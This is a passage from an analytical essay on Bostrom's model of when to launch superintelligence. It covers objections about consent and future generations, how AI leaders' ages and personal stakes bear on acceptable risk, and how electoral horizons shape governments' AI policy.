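However good life becomes, the acceptable risk p* stays below (m0 + r) / (s + m0 + r), which is Binder's formula with the discount rate and the individual's death rate in place of the risk of extinction. In the example, this limit is 20 per cent without discounting, 35 per cent at a discount rate of 3 per cent, and 56 per cent at 10 per cent. A patient person wouldn't take a 50 per cent risk even for a perfect life, because the same life will still be available in a few years at a lower risk.

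Even without discounting, people may value their later centuries less than their next few decades. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. Bostrom allows for this with a utility function that gives each extra year a little less value, with a curvature of 0.26 taken from research in health economics. This lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the discount rate is 3 per cent, and life is twice as good after the launch. Without discounting, the same curvature implies that a person with 40 years left would accept the coin toss only if winning gave them about 102 years instead of 80, so anyone who would refuse even at 102 years is more cautious than the model assumes.

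### Reaching AGI fast and pausing before deployment

Safety research may go faster once researchers can study the dangerous system itself. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into two phases. The first lasts until artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not distinguish sharply from superintelligence, is technically ready. The second is a deliberate pause before large-scale deployment.

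In his scenarios, safety work removes 5 or 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year during the first phase. Once AGI exists, the yearly rate jumps to 70 per cent for about four months, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. It then drops to 25 per cent for a year, to 5 or 10 per cent for five years, and to 2 per cent after that. He keeps the 3 per cent discount rate, the mild curvature and the assumption that life becomes twice as good.

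One scenario has AGI arriving in five years, with safety progress of 5 per cent a year both before it arrives and in the five-year stage of the pause:

| Risk if launched today | Best pause after AGI arrives | Resulting launch date | Best launch date if AGI could arrive at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 months | 5.3 years from now | 4 months from now |
| 20% | 9 months | 5.8 years from now | 16 months from now |
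| 50% | 16 months | 6.3 years from now | 16 months from now |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 7.2 years from now | 7.2 years from now |

The last column is the source of the paper's slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Unless the starting risk is very high, the best plan is to reach AGI as quickly as possible and then pause. The first 16 months of the pause cut the risk by 48 per cent, which would take more than 12 years of safety work at the earlier rate, so it makes sense to start the pause soon.

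With a starting risk of 50 per cent, AGI has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if launched by the slower route and a 26 per cent chance if launched by the faster one. The faster route is still better in the model, despite the extra 6 percentage points of risk, because fewer people die while waiting and the better life begins five years sooner. The model also assumes that hurrying to AGI does no harm beyond the loss of those years of safety work.

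The pauses are short largely because of the assumed schedule of safety progress. Across the eight scenarios and seven starting risks in the main table, some pause is best in 44 cases, and in 32 of those the best pause ends exactly when an assumed stage of progress does. Nobody knows whether there would be a burst of rapid progress or how long it would last. If it lasted four years instead of 16 months, the best pauses would generally be longer.

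Bostrom also models the case where nobody knows how dangerous the system is. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, and a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing catastrophe has a 30 per cent chance of failing the test. Testing helps only if the people in charge act on the results, and the best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and to wait after failures. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly.

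A race makes it easy to follow the first half of the slogan, hurrying to AGI, but hard to follow the second, pausing once it is reached. A leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, and Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, and the best pause in his model is often longer. Companies that hurry to AGI and then cannot pause would take on the extra danger without the burst of safety work that was supposed to justify it.

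Impatience could also cause endless delay, because people discount the near future most steeply. Bostrom compares a decision-maker on launch day to a swimmer who balks at cold water. An ordinary discount rate would have to be around 50 per cent a minute to explain the swimmer's reluctance. If the danger of the launch feels greater than its rewards, the decision-maker may postpone it again on every new launch date. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this procrastination, and worries about it more where one company or an international body controls the timing.

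### Existing people and future generations

All these results depend on the person-affecting view. Bostrom is best known for arguing from the impersonal view, as in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). That paper argues that because galaxies last for billions of years, even a delay of ten million years would waste only a small part of what humanity could eventually do with them, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a longer delay than that. It also notes that the person-affecting view gives much more weight to speed, because people alive now have to survive long enough to benefit. The two papers are consistent, but a reader of the later one could easily miss how much the choice of view matters.

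The timing model can be changed to give humanity's survival an extra value, beyond what present people gain from it, that a few years' delay does not reduce. This value is measured in years of life for each person now alive. With no discounting, no change in the quality of life and safety progress of 10 per cent a year, an immediate launch is acceptable at a risk of up to 19 per cent if the extra value is zero, 11 per cent if it is 1,400 years (the same as each person's own prize) and 2 per cent if it is 14,000 years. Someone who gives future generations even a modest share of their concern could easily arrive at 14,000 years, since far more people could live in the future than are alive today.

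In reply to one comment on the paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that it is the view he would endorse all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like one party in a "moral parliament", and is worth studying separately. He had planned to analyse the timing from the impersonal view as well, but left that for future work that "might never get done". Another commenter objected that if earlier generations had reasoned from the person-affecting view, they would have staked everything on tenuous chances of immortality, and humanity might well have died out long ago.

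Bostrom and this commenter also disagreed about which view is closer to how governments behave. The commenter pointed to nuclear waste policies that plan for hundreds of years, and argued that almost any politician would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such long-term concerns than on the present population, and often leave their successors large debts. Another participant cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked in the plainest terms did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. This evidence doesn't settle how much governments and voters ought to care about future generations, but it suggests that they care somewhat, though much less than the impersonal view requires.

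### Killing most people so that the rest live longer

In a footnote to the paper, Bostrom remarks that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies at launch. A commenter built a sharper objection on this by imagining a deal that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the other 3 per cent 1,400 years of life. Under the now-or-never arithmetic, this deal is as good as a 97 per cent chance of extinction, yet almost everyone would find the deal abhorrent.

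The commenter added that the gamble with extinction is worse, because if 3 per cent of people survive, they can have descendants and rebuild, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do so. The timing model has the same problem at lower levels of risk. With safety progress of 5 per cent a year, a launch is acceptable under the model once the risk falls to 32 per cent, which on this reading is equivalent to killing about a third of humanity to lengthen the lives of the rest.

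Bostrom replied that he had not called a 97 per cent risk acceptable. The simple model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, and he built the later models because the simple one leaves so much out. He also suggested that killing people differs morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. A deal that kills most people also leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives, which some people consider bad in itself.

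The point about inequality has some force, but it favours everyone dying over some people surviving, which few people would accept. The distinction between killing and letting technology advance is weaker here than it sounds, because somebody has to decide to launch the AI. A company that does so knowing it imposes a one-in-three chance of death on everyone is not merely letting something happen. The comparison with surgery leaves out this risk to other people, because a heart patient risks only their own life.

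In the models, death is also the worst possible outcome. Another commenter objected that an AI controlled by a few powerful people could leave everyone else in inescapable servitude, which might be worse. Including this outcome would lower every threshold in the paper. However, Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction.

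### Preferences, consent and policy

Even people who care only about those now alive might reject the calculation, because it counts only the length and quality of life and leaves out most of what people want. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that ordinary people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand.

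Bostrom replied that love for children favours a later launch but love for parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. AI might also help people understand the world better. He treated the wish for the world not to end as part of the impersonal analysis, which he had set aside. That seems to be a mistake, because existing people have this wish, and a view concerned with their interests has reason to count it. Unlike love for children, the wish has no obvious counterpart that favours an earlier launch.

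The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that many people share the enthusiasm for very long lives in Bostrom's paper. He thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He notes that an immediate launch can be the best option in the paper even at a 95 per cent risk. In Bostrom's tables, however, this happens only when safety work achieves nothing and nobody discounts the future.

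Medicine might also greatly extend lives without superintelligence, and several commenters complained that the main tables give this no probability. Bostrom agrees that such advances would justify longer delays. If AGI were ready today, with a 50 per cent starting risk and a 3 per cent discount rate, he calculates that the best pause in one scenario would be 16 months. If medicine had already cut the death rate to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent. He considers such a breakthrough more plausible if AGI is decades away. He expects that near-AGI systems, if they change death rates much at first, will raise them by making weapons and conflict more dangerous.

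Haggstrom's deepest objection is about consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He finds it shockingly elitist that the paper does not mention consent. Bostrom told Kulveit, who had raised a similar point, that a patient can make the final decision about surgery and still want someone to work out the odds, so an analysis of the consequences does not have to settle who should decide. This reply is fair but incomplete, because the odds differ from patient to patient. The old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, so no single date would suit everyone who has to bear the risk.

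Bostrom writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations". Nobody controls the timing completely, and attempts to control it can backfire. A pause might come too early and use up public patience, move the work to military projects or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. Computing power and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, causing AI to advance explosively once the pause ends. He gives no probabilities for these outcomes and leaves them out of his estimates of the best launch date.

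Haggstrom objects to a different caveat, the passage that adopts the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for future work. He calls it "a kind of deniability clause" and accuses the paper of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which an author can retreat to a modest claim about one moral view while readers come away with a bold claim about speeding up AI. He worries especially about one possible reader, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who he believes is driven more by glory and ambition than by money.

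## Leaders' ages, personal stakes and hopes of living longer

The timing models describe an average person, but the people who set the speed of AI have their own ages, fortunes and reputations. Their ages can be entered directly into the formula for acceptable risk at launch.

For someone who cares only about their own life, m0 is their own yearly chance of dying. If a successful launch makes life longer but no better, the acceptable risk is

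p* = (m0 - m1) / (s + m0 + r)

Suppose two leaders discount at 3 per cent a year and expect safety work to remove 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. One expects to live another ten years and the other another 50, so their yearly death rates are 10 and 2 per cent. A successful launch would give either of them the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes. They accept risks of

(0.1 - 0.0007) / 0.23 = 43%, and (0.02 - 0.0007) / 0.15 = 13%

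The gap depends on how much AI extends life. The table also shows how long it would be best for each leader to wait if launching today carried a 50 per cent risk.

| Expected years left | Risk accepted if AI gives 1,400 years | Wait | Risk accepted if AI adds 20 years | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 1.6 years | 29% | 5.4 years |
| 30 | 20% | 9.0 years | 8% | 17.5 years |
| 50 | 13% | 13.2 years | 4% | 24.8 years |

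If AI adds only 20 years to each leader's life, both become more careful, but the younger one's caution increases much more. Twenty years triples the remaining life of someone with ten years left, but extends that of someone with 50 years left by only 40%. The older leader accepts more than seven times as much risk as the younger one, up from a little over three times.

Assuming a constant death rate again exaggerates the hurry, because what a leader loses by waiting another year depends on his chance of dying in that year. Tannira and Bettencourt give life-table figures that put this chance at 1 to 1.6 per cent at age 65, so the acceptable risk is 7 to 10 per cent. A constant rate based on 18 remaining years would make it 30 per cent. The acceptable risk is 18 per cent for a man of 73, whose chance of dying within a year is roughly 3 per cent, and 2 per cent for a man in his forties, whose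 chance is roughly 0.3 per cent.

The ages of AI company founders weaken the idea that they are rushing to save their own lives. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are in their early forties. If they wanted only to live as long as possible, they should insist on a very safe AI launch, with a risk of no more than 2 per cent. Expecting life to be twice as good afterwards would raise that limit to 13 per cent, but people with billions of dollars already live well, so they have less reason to expect such an improvement.

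Poor health appears to give old people little further reason to hurry. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. To those patients, a healthy year was therefore worth at most about a tenth more than a year in their current health. Allowing for this raises the acceptable risk for someone with ten years left only from 43 to 44 per cent.

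Bostrom also suggests that leaders' ages could cause too much delay. If the people who control deployment are never very old or very sick, concern for their own survival gives them reason to wait for decades. By then, other fairly young and healthy people with the same reason to wait may have replaced them.

### What leaders have said and done about longer lives

MIT Technology Review's *Sam Altman invested $180 million into a company trying to delay death* (2023) revealed that Altman, then 37, had supplied all the starting money for Retro Biosciences. The company aims to add ten years to the healthy human lifespan (Fortune, 2023). By January 2025, it was raising another $1 billion, some of it from Altman, for trials of three drugs, including a possible treatment for Alzheimer's disease (Fortune, 2025).

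An investment of this size suggests that Altman takes extending life seriously, perhaps including his own. But it is weak evidence about AI, because rich people in technology fund longevity research whether or not they build AI. The journalist Amy Dockser Marcus lists Altman alongside Brian Armstrong and Jeff Bezos. Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, co-founded a company working to rejuvenate cells, and Bezos reportedly backed another.

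Amodei's best-known reason for urgency is his father's death. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), based partly on interviews with him, reports that his father died in 2006 of a rare illness that killed half its patients, and that within four years a breakthrough allowed doctors to cure 95 per cent of cases. Amodei said he gets angry when people call him a doomer who wants to slow things down, and that he warns about risk "so that we don't have to slow down".

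In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. Among other results, he expected the human lifespan to double to 150. After that, medicine might improve fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want, though he added that this might not be biologically possible. He called the whole prospect a humanitarian triumph and wrote that his friends' and colleagues' children might grow up thinking of disease as people now think of scurvy.

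His father's death seems to have made the harm of delay vivid to Amodei, but none of this is evidence that he fears his own death. Nor has his father's death made him oppose all restraint. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reports that in the same period Amodei called for regulation and said that the ability to handle AI's risks was not keeping up with the technology.

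Hassabis of Google DeepMind also talks mostly about other people's health. He told Fortune (2026) that simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient" at Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where he works on new medicines. *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (Nickson, 2026), a June interview, describes him as believing AI will help cure every disease within a decade.

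In August 2026, Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's head, announced that Hassabis would spend more time at Isomorphic. The blog post *Cure all disease* (2026) quotes Hassabis as saying that improving human health should be AI's main application, and that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world". The second remark is also a public defence of the industry, so it is poor evidence of a private motive. His move towards Isomorphic is better evidence, but it shifts his time to drug discovery, and a company can design drugs with specialised models without racing to build AGI.

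Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, has been less consistent. *Elon Musk says humans are ‘pre-programmed to die’ and longevity is ‘solvable’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that in January 2026, aged 54, he called a longer lifespan a solvable problem. At Davos later that month, he said he had not spent much time on ageing, according to a World Economic Forum transcript. He thought it highly likely that people would find ways to extend life, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Claims Living Forever Is 'Highly Likely'* also quotes him saying that there is "some benefit to death", because a society whose people lived for ever might become rigid.

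Heads of state are usually older than founders. Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping were both 72 when a live microphone picked them up talking about long life at a military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, according to Mediaite's *Hot Mic Catches Putin and Xi Discussing Living Forever*. Oman Observer's *Hot mic picks up Putin and Xi discussing organ transplants and immortality* (2025) reports that Putin's interpreter said in Chinese that people could have organs transplanted again and again and "even achieve immortality". Xi replied that some people predict lifespans of 150 years this century. Putin's own words are inaudible, and neither man mentioned AI before the sound faded.

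Putin's government is spending money on longevity research, whereas Xi only repeated a prediction. The News' *Inside Putin’s $26bn quest for longevity* (2026) describes a state programme that includes gene therapy, printed organs and organs grown in miniature pigs. Scientists in the programme say they have printed human cartilage and a mouse's thyroid gland, and they hope to replace human organs by 2030. Semafor's *Putin, Xi discuss immortality in hot-mic moment* (2025) points out that repeated transplants may not achieve much because ageing affects the whole body.

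Putin's fear of death is one possible explanation for the programme, but there are others. The Moscow Times' *Russia develops anti-aging vaccine targeting cellular aging* (2026) connects the programme with Russia's ageing population and demographic decline. In Meduza's *Who wants to live forever* (2024), a source close to the Kremlin says that Mikhail Kovalchuk, a friend of Putin's who runs a nuclear research centre and is "obsessed with immortality", brought the idea to the president.

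### Wealth, fame and being the one who builds it

A longer life differs from most other personal stakes because a leader can get it without winning. If a rival builds a safe superintelligence, the resulting medicines should work just as well for the leaders of losing companies. Someone who only wants to live longer should welcome success by any developer and prefer that the safest one come first, unless they expect the winner to withhold the treatments. Wealth, fame and the satisfaction of having built superintelligence go mainly to whoever gets there first, so they explain racing better than the hope of a long life does.

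Bostrom mentions these motives only briefly. In a footnote, he writes that some people might have idiosyncratic reasons for speeding up AGI, such as "glory, profit, influence". Elsewhere he writes that people directly involved in a successful launch might gain a disproportionate share of the profits and glory. His calculations leave out such gains, though they would be easy to include.

Let B be the value to a leader of being the one who launches superintelligence, measured in years of ordinary life, and suppose at first that the leader enjoys it even if the launch goes wrong. As before, C is the present value of life after a successful launch. Waiting now also delays B, and the leader may die before getting it, so the acceptable risk rises by

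(m0 + r) × B / [C × (s + m0 + r)]

With the same discount rate and safety progress as before, a leader with 40 expected years left would accept a risk of up to 16 per cent without B. If B is worth five years of life and the leader keeps it even when the launch fails, the acceptable risk rises to 21 per cent. If the leader enjoys B only when the launch succeeds, it rises to 18 per cent. A prize the leader keeps after failure encourages more recklessness because the leader loses less in a catastrophe.

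Musk has come close to saying that he would value an AI launch even if it went badly. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, he predicted that AI would probably be good for humanity. Even if it was not, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen" (Fortune, 2025). The remark may have been a joke or a way of coping with worry. Taken literally, it means he wants AI to arrive within his lifetime, which favours haste, although someone else's launch could also satisfy that wish.

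In October 2026, a headline in Fortune's coverage of Dario Amodei put the combined share of Anthropic's seven co-founders at $200 billion, or nearly $29 billion each. But in Jones's model with gamma at 2, a billionaire already has almost all the wellbeing money can provide, so is unlikely to risk death for another $10 billion of personal consumption. Money can still buy influence and pay for causes its owner cares about. Fortune also reported that each of Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity.

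Haggstrom suspects that Amodei wants glory more than money, largely because of how Amodei's 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* ends. Its final paragraph praises humanity's courage in dark circumstances and finishes with "We have no time to lose." Haggstrom thinks this shows that Amodei sees himself as a superhero. The paragraph is weak evidence for that, because many authors would write a rousing ending about a cause they believed in.

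### Whether older leaders take more risks

Theory does not clearly predict how older leaders will behave. They have fewer years to lose, which could make them bolder, but aggression tends to decline through adult life, especially in men. No study has tested whether a leader's age affects how fast their company develops AI, and the nearest evidence comes from research on war.

Horowitz, McDermott and Stam (2005), in *Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations*, examined more than 100,000 pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. In general, countries with older leaders were more likely to start and escalate militarised disputes. The pattern was strongest in regimes between democracy and autocracy. In personalist regimes, where power rests with one individual, the relative risk of conflict instead fell as leaders aged.

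These are correlations, and countries don't choose their leaders at random. Voters who expect a war may prefer an older, more experienced candidate, in which case the danger of war explains the leader's age rather than the reverse.

To get around this problem, *Leader age and international conflict* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2024) studied close elections between candidates of very different ages. Who wins such an election is almost a matter of luck, so countries that elected the older candidate should otherwise be similar to those that elected the younger one. Countries where the older candidate barely won were much less likely to enter a military conflict. The effect was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the president's party also controlled the legislature.

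This is the opposite of the earlier finding, and the design is better suited to showing cause and effect. But few national elections are both very close and fought between candidates of very different ages, so the sample is small, and small samples can produce impressive results by chance. Another study of close elections found that the result changed the lifespans of American governors by five to ten years. The finding was statistically significant, but the blog post *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020) rejects it, partly on grounds of common sense.

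Candidates in a close election can also differ in more than age. An older politician who almost ties with a younger one may be more moderate, or may have served longer in the army. *Seeing like a district*, which examines what close elections can show about leaders' characteristics, lists many studies that use close elections to study party or gender, which are also correlated with other traits.

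Even a firm result about war would not transfer easily to AI. A war offers an ageing president no extra years of life, so these studies do not test the reasoning behind the formula. They also cover national leaders, and the close elections were all in democracies. A company's founder faces no voters, and Xi faces no competitive election. At most, the studies give some reason to doubt that older leaders are generally more reckless.

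### From a stake to a motive

A leader who stands to gain from speed may be hurrying for other reasons. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, a founder in his forties who cared only about the length of his own life would accept a launch risk of about 2 per cent. One who cared equally about everyone now alive would accept about 5 per cent, because 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year and his own chance of dying is lower. The humanitarian case for speed is therefore stronger than the selfish one for the founders. A founder who launches at a risk of 20 per cent has some other reason, or believes that the risk is much lower.

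Hassabis and Amodei said in January 2026 that they would back a joint pause. That is better evidence of why they hurry than their speeches about disease, because a leader who hurries because people are dying, or because he will die himself, has reason to refuse a pause even if every rival accepts it. If they meant it, competition explains more of their speed than the wish for AI to arrive early does. But they risked nothing by saying it, since nobody was in a position to arrange such a pause, and six months earlier Amodei had presented his warnings as a way to avoid slowing down.

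Bostrom argues that love for children and love for parents may roughly cancel out across the population. They don't cancel out for an elderly leader, whose parents have probably died.

Caring about one young person removes much of the difference that a leader's age makes. If a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk, the best wait for the leader with ten years left is about a year and a half, and the acceptable risk is 43 per cent. If that leader cares as much about a child with 50 years left as about themselves, the best wait rises to nearly six years and the acceptable risk falls to about 27 per cent.

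Extending lives without AGI would also reduce the hurry to build it, especially for older people. If Retro's treatments gave ten extra years to someone with ten years left, the risk that person would accept from an AI launch would fall from 43 to 27 per cent. Expecting such treatments would reduce the hurry even before they existed. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that medicine will slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years for a much safer AI would then lead to no more deaths among them than waiting less than ten years does now. If Altman's investment and the Russian programme worked, they could therefore make their backers more patient about AI.

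## Elections and terms of office

Most leaders leave office long before they die. Donald Trump's second term ends in January 2029, and the American constitution bars him from a third. Governments rarely build advanced AI themselves, but they affect how fast it develops through export controls, testing rules and permits for data centres. A government that considers only the period before the next election gives full weight to the growth from AI investment, which arrives straight away, and leaves much of the danger to its successors.

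### A four-year horizon and a ten-year risk

Suppose a policy of faster AI development would make life 3 per cent better in each of the next ten years, but would carry a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over those years. The chance of catastrophe is then about 1.05 per cent a year and 4.1 per cent over a four-year term, so a president who ignores everything after the term counts less than half of the risk.

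The president also sees less of the loss. A catastrophe during the term comes on average halfway through it, so it costs only two of the years that the president counts. With a hazard rate h and a horizon of T years, the smallest improvement in life that makes the policy worthwhile is roughly

h × T / 2

This is the chance of catastrophe, hT, multiplied by the half of the horizon it destroys. The danger might also grow as AI becomes more powerful, so the last two columns of the table keep the ten-year risk at 10 per cent but let the hazard rise steadily from zero.

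| Years counted | Risk seen, even hazard | Smallest gain accepted | Risk seen, rising hazard | Smallest gain accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 4.1% | 2.1% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.4% | 10% | 3.5% |

With a gain of 3 per cent, a president who looks four years ahead accepts the policy in both cases, while one who looks ten years ahead refuses it in both.

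But extinction would kill former presidents too. A president who expects to live another ten years, and values each year equally, belongs in the bottom row. A short term therefore better explains why a leader neglects harms they will survive, such as a debt or a flood, than why they would gamble with extinction. To accept that gamble, the president must also doubt the danger or care very little about life after office.

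Terms of office can discourage even a patient president from being cautious, because a successor can undo safety measures. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If there is an even chance at each election that the winner will scrap a safety programme, a ten-year programme that must survive two elections has a one-in-four chance of being completed. With continuous compounding, that is equivalent to discounting the completed programme's benefits by an extra 14 per cent a year for ten years.

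### Political business cycles

William Nordhaus, the climate economist who criticised the Stern Review, published the best-known theory of electoral horizons in 1975. Its premise, as Nordhaus (1989) later put it, is that voters care about the economy and politicians care about power.

Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, gives a simplified version with two periods, one just after an election and one just before the next. Inflation that is higher than people expect raises output and lowers unemployment for a while. Voters expect inflation to stay where it was in the previous period. They dislike both inflation and unemployment, but by election day they have partly forgotten the first period, so the government maximises

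support in the first period / (1 + f) + support in the second period

where f is the rate at which voters forget. The government's best plan is to hold inflation down after the election and accept a recession, which also lowers expected inflation. It then lets inflation rise before the next vote, when the boom will do it most good. In Dubois's equations, the difference in output between the boom and the slump is proportional to 1 + f. Voters who give the first period half weight (f = 1) therefore get a cycle twice as large as voters who forget nothing.

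The model assumes that governments can fool voters in the same way at every election. If voters foresaw the inflation, there would be no boom. Economists later revised the theory to include rational voters who cannot immediately see how competent their government is. In their version, the government spends heavily before the vote to look competent, and the costs stay hidden for a time. This version fits AI better, since companies and officials know more than voters do about how dangerous a new system is.

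The evidence for these cycles is weak. Among the early tests of inflation and unemployment that Dubois lists, seven papers support Nordhaus and seven do not. Later studies were mostly of budgets. Mandon and Cazals (2019), in *Political Budget Cycles*, pooled 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate spending or taxes to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results that show such manipulation.

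If governments cannot reliably produce a boom with their own budgets, they are unlikely to time one through private AI investment. But the failure to find regular cycles doesn't show that politicians are patient, because a government that was equally short-sighted every year would produce no cycle.

### Voters and disaster preparedness

Like AI safety work, flood defences cost money now to prevent a loss that may never happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes for the president's party at five elections from 1988 to 2004. Raising relief payments in a county from $1 to $10 a person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, or one extra vote for roughly $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes.

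Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent about $3 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness. By one estimate, each $1 spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage in a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. This is an average, and the next dollar might achieve less if governments had already paid for the most urgent projects.

The study's tests suggest that impatience is only part of the problem, although its title refers to short-sighted voters. If voters had short memories, relief in the last year before an election should have mattered more than relief over three years, but the effects were similar. Voters also ignored preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term. Nearly half of the benefit of preparedness came within one election cycle, so a re-elected president could have enjoyed much of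 it. Relief spent on collective goods, such as clearing debris, won no votes either. Voters rewarded direct payments to individuals, which nobody receives for a flood that was prevented.

Unlike the earlier study, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) asked people directly what they wanted. In its 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69 per cent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 per cent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending more on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending more on relief.

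The two studies are compatible if voters value prevention but seldom hear about it. The survey told all respondents what the governor had done, whereas a real governor who strengthens a dam may get no coverage. Because people may answer surveys in ways that make them look good, Gilens and colleagues also looked at real votes. They found that 82 per cent of statewide referendums on disaster preparedness had passed, against 75 per cent of referendums in general. The difference means little because only 11 referendums were on preparedness, but voters clearly do not reject prevention when asked to vote on it.

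AI safety work is even harder to see than a dam. To get credit for it, a government would have to publicise what it had prevented, which is difficult if the danger has never occurred.

### Leaders who cannot run again

American states provide a more direct test of political horizons, because only some governors can stand for re-election. *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices* (Besley and Case, 1995) treated this as a difference in discount rates. In data from 1950 to 1986, taxes and spending changed when a governor could not run again, but only if the governor was a Democrat. The effect faded when Besley and Case added later years.

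Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose found a likely reason in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011). Many states had moved from a one-term limit to a two-term limit, so later governors who could not run again had already won re-election once. To separate the effects of experience and incentives, they compared first-term governors who could run again with those who could not. Under governors who could, the state's economy grew nearly 0.7 percentage points a year faster, and spending and taxes were 4 to 5 per cent lower. Governors in a final second term outperformed first-term governors who could not run again by a similar margin. Their experience, and the chance voters had already had to remove bad governors, made up for the weaker incentive.

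The prospect of another election seems to make governors work harder for voters. Whether that favours caution depends on what voters want. List and Sturm (2006) found that electoral incentives strongly affected environmental policy, and that governors of states with many green voters spent less on the environment once they could not run again. If voters want AI development to slow, a leader who cannot run again has less reason to slow it.

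Cipullo, Franzoni and Klarin (2025), in *Fiscal Policy and Politicians' Term Length*, studied 21 states that lengthened governors' terms from two years to four. The longer terms reduced state spending by 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of GDP, mostly through cuts to current spending. This fits the idea that governors with more time prefer investment to quick rewards. The reduction came mainly where governors could run again and expected a close race, and in states where more households had owned a radio in 1930, so voters were better informed.

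In election years, governors with four-year terms behaved much like those with two-year terms. They spent less than the two-year governors only in the years between elections, which suggests that a longer term postpones electoral pressure without removing it. This evidence comes from state budgets, which differ greatly from AI, and none of the governors studied was deciding whether to risk a catastrophe.

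### Growth before the vote

Estimates of how much AI investment contributes to American economic growth depend on how economists measure it. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported that AI could be driving about a third of that growth. In November, EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reported the 1.3-point estimate by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo.

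*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) gives a much lower estimate. Furman ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the data centre boom, and found that the investment had raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent, because most of the equipment is imported and imports don't add to American output. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6 per cent and lowered unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. Furman notes that this is one model, but an estimate that leaves out imports will exaggerate how much a slowdown in AI would cost.

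These gains come from spending on AI, and they arrive before anyone has used the new computers. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, judge that AI's effect on productivity is still small. So an incumbent benefits soonest from construction and share prices. Neither requires launching a dangerous system early, though share prices do depend on investors expecting AI companies to keep advancing.

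A slowdown would also hurt the economy quickly. In Furman's model, ending the building boom and losing the AI gains in share prices would roughly reverse their economic effects, and faster than those effects built up. A president who imposed a strict pause would face the economic damage before the next election, while voters would not see the catastrophe the pause might have prevented.

Officials have also made this argument. In November 2025 David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. His figure is far above Furman's estimate, but the belief can drive policy even if it is exaggerated.

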